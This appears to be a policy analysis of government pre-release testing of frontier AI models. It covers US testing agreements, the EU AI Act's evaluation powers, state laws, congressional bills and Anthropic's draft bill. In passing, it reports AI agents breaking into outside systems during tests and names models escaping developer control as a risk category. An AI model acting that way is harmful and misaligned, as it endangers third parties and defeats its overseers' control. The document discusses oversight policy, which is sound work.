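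The evidence that participation is voluntary is mostly the absence of known penalties. No known agreement penalizes refusal, and no company is publicly known to have lost a federal contract for withholding a model. Meta had not signed a testing agreement by late June, and the government's known response was to send it e-mails. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British testers in September and launched it anyway.

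The Pentagon used its purchasing power against Anthropic by labelling the company a supply chain risk, in a dispute unrelated to testing. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Even so, other companies will have noticed that the administration was willing to take such a step.

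The two June cases don't fit neatly into either argument, because neither company had refused to be tested. Anthropic had worked with government evaluators for almost two years, and OpenAI had been previewing its model for a month. Officials seem to have intervened because the models were good at hacking, and cooperation did not protect either company. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

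The pressure in the United States is real for a model that is near the top in cyber skills, and probably weak for other models. It also comes without rules. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, who called the result an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent limits on the government's power. Companies were unsure who was in charge, since the order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department and the request to OpenAI came from the White House.

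Britain has nothing similar. Its institute can ask, and ministers can telephone, but no official there has been known to hold up a release.

### What the law requires so far

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Does a government test the model? | Can a government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 | The AI Office can demand access | It can make a company restrict or withdraw a model |
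| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | No | No |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill | Not passed | Yes, through the Energy Department | Yes, if the developer does not take part |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulated to lawmakers; due for revision | No, private evaluators do | Yes, through a court, if a catastrophe is imminent |
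| UK legislation | Promised, but no bill | Undecided | Undecided |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must then evaluate the model (including by attacking it), reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

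A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. It covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the code write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model. They also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is much like one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Companies can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but the Act still applies to their models.

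Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself when a company's documents do not show whether the company is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. If the Office finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing access is enough to incur one.

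The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

This is the strongest power of its kind in any of the three jurisdictions, but the Act does not require the AI Office to test a model before launch, and officials need a reason to start an evaluation. A company could receive a demand for access months after launch. CAISI and UK AISI often see models earlier, but they have no right to access them.

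### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report on its risks that discloses how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

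SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The federal arrangements mostly don't cover risk from internal use. The state receives the companies' conclusions without access to the models to check them, much as the federal government did under Biden's reporting rule.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators first passed would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

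Neither state requires developers to submit models for government testing, and neither has an agency with the staff to test them. California has started to build private testing instead. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a system for certifying independent evaluators and a register of AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

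### What happened in Congress

The clearest federal proposal for compulsory testing is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers would have to take part and supply any material requested, potentially including a model's weights. They could not release an advanced model without doing so, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

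The idea gained support a year later, after AI agents broke into outside systems during tests and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported on 15 September that the two senators had pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to move faster with a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz of Texas objected, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Warner's bill was one of two AI safety bills that Republican senators blocked this way that month. Also on 29 September, the chief executives signed the White House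 Accord.

Cruz's objection shows only that the bill lacked unanimous support. The Senate never voted on the bill's merits, and hardly any contested bill would pass by unanimous consent.

As chairman of the Commerce Committee, Cruz was also negotiating separate legislation with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. A draft from Senate negotiators would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of September, their talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that there was no bipartisan agreement yet and that the committee could take up a bill only after the November elections. There seems to be no later report that it has done so.

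### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan

Meanwhile, Anthropic was circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its frontier models. They would have to report certain kinds of imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

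Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. A judge in Washington would make the decision (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026).

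Anthropic's draft bill angered safety advocates. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. That is plausible, because Lutnick needed only a letter to take two models off the market in June. If the draft had replaced that power, he would have had to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, and a report that Fable 5 could find some software flaws would not have been nearly enough.

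The word "imminent" is a problem for any system based on testing, because an evaluation shows what a model can do but rarely that somebody is about to do it. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy was alarming, but a court might reasonably ask who was going to be attacked and when. A standard based on the model's ability and the strength of its safeguards would suit the evidence that testers produce.

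Anthropic promised to revise at least part of the draft and conceded that the passage overriding state laws was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has asked for more than the draft contains. In June he wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found that it presented "unacceptable risks", with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He did not require the risks to be imminent. In November, in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he went further and proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next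 one, but he opposes a general pause.

These ideas would involve the government much earlier than any existing agreement does. Officials now see a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and by then it may have been writing its developer's code for months.

Axios reported in December that Sacks had dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", the charge being that a leading company wants rules its challengers can't afford to follow. The charge deserves an answer because Anthropic would gain if compliance costs kept competitors away from the frontier. Thresholds partly address it. California exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its heaviest duties, and a federal law could do the same. But thresholds would not help a well-funded newcomer, and Anthropic's staff would know better than anyone in Congress how to write a test that Anthropic passes.

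Sacks's position also has a weakness. He opposed the 90-day review in the May draft of Trump's order, according to the Brennan Center, and then defended the export controls on Anthropic as a reluctant last resort. A company can't plan around controls that arrive by letter on a Friday evening the way it can plan around a rule it dislikes.

### Britain's missing bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put "binding regulation" on the few companies developing the most powerful models. Ministers have since become more open to compulsory testing, but they do not appear to have introduced a bill by early December 2026.

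The British government may be reluctant to upset American companies that give it access nobody else outside the US government has, but that reason looks less convincing after Mythos 5.1.

### What a duty would gain

A legal duty would cover companies that refuse voluntary testing, which may be the ones most worth testing. In Europe, Meta could decline the code of practice, but it can't decline an evaluation under Article 92 unless it keeps its models out of the European market. A national law would have less effect on Chinese developers that publish their weights from abroad, though testers can download those models without permission.

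A legal duty could also set a timetable for testing, which the agreements are not known to do. A law could require developers to provide a working version of a model, with and without its safeguards, a set number of days before launch. If a developer sent a faulty version, as OpenAI did with o1, the waiting period could start again. Companies feel pressure to keep to launch dates. Lau and colleagues cite a September New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule.

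Common rules would also reduce the companies' legal risk. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September and Altman agreed, four customers brought a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company of breaking antitrust law by coordinating. Whatever the merits of the suit, competitors that privately agree to slow down take a greater legal risk than they would by obeying a statute. Anthropic wrote after the June episode that the rules should become "strong regulation" and apply equally to every frontier developer.

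A legal duty would not guarantee more money for testing. Congress could write a budget into the law or charge developers a fee, as many financial regulators do. But it could also create the duty without funding it, and CAISI is already short of money for its existing tasks.

### What a duty would cost

A common worry is that laws take a year or more to pass while AI changes within months. The computing thresholds in the European and Californian laws, for example, could soon be out of date. A good law would let an agency set and update the technical details, but Congress or Parliament would have to trust the agency to do so.

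Candour is harder to protect under a legal duty. Developers have shared sensitive material with testers that no known agreement obliged them to hand over. Once a regulator can use what it learns against a company, the company's lawyers will want to review everything before it is shared. The testers might then receive every model on time but understand each one less well. Banks still talk to their supervisors after decades of compulsory supervision, so a legal duty need not end candour altogether. The loss would probably be worst in the first few years.

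Very few people can do the work, too. If five or six companies each had to submit every major model, and could not launch until CAISI had finished testing it, models would queue for a staff of a few dozen. Officials would then have to choose between rushing the tests and delaying products that hospitals and security teams wanted. A legal duty that lets the government block a release requires far more testers than one that doesn't, because the government has to be ready to defend each decision in court.

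The most serious objection is that officials could abuse a legal power to block releases. The White House has already interfered with the American centre's leadership and publications, and the same officials would hold the new power. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies.

But that complaint is about a system with no AI licensing law. The administration took Fable 5 off the market using a statute written for other purposes, without published criteria, an outside review or any finding that Anthropic could read and contest. The lack of an AI law did not keep politics out of the decision. A new law might do better if it required written reasons and a quick appeal, and if it stopped officials from using export controls to avoid its limits. Without that last condition, companies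 could be subject to both the new law and export controls used in this way.

### Designs in between

A legislature could require only access. Developers above a threshold would have to give the government a nearly finished model, say 30 days before launch, along with a version without safeguards. They could then launch the model regardless of what the testers had found. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its limited launch, so a duty of this length would have been a small burden for it.

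This design deals with holdouts and late deliveries, and a hostile official could do little harm with it. It also keeps the queue short, because an unfinished test would not delay anyone. Its weakness is that if testers found that a model would readily help someone make a pathogen, the government could only warn the developer, tell the public or look for another legal power to act. A developer that ignored the warning would know that officials had a written record of it, which could matter a great deal in a later lawsuit.

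Lawmakers could add a short emergency hold. The agency might get two more weeks by giving written reasons, and anything longer would need a court's approval. Test results should be able to meet the standard for that approval. Anthropic's draft includes court approval but sets the standard too high.

A cheaper option is to require disclosure. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe the role of outside evaluators. A similar rule could make each company state, on the day it launches a model, whether it had offered the model to CAISI or UK AISI, for how long, and in what form. The rule would need almost no new staff, and companies would still be free to refuse testing. Anthropic would have had to announce that it had withheld Mythos 5.1, which the public instead learned from the press.

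Certified private evaluators, as in California's new laws, would ease the shortage of government testers. But they would be seeking work from the companies they judge, and they could not ask a model questions based on classified knowledge of weapons unless the government gave them clearance. They could still take over much of the routine testing of safeguards and ordinary software skills, leaving CAISI's few specialists free for biology and the hardest cyber tests.
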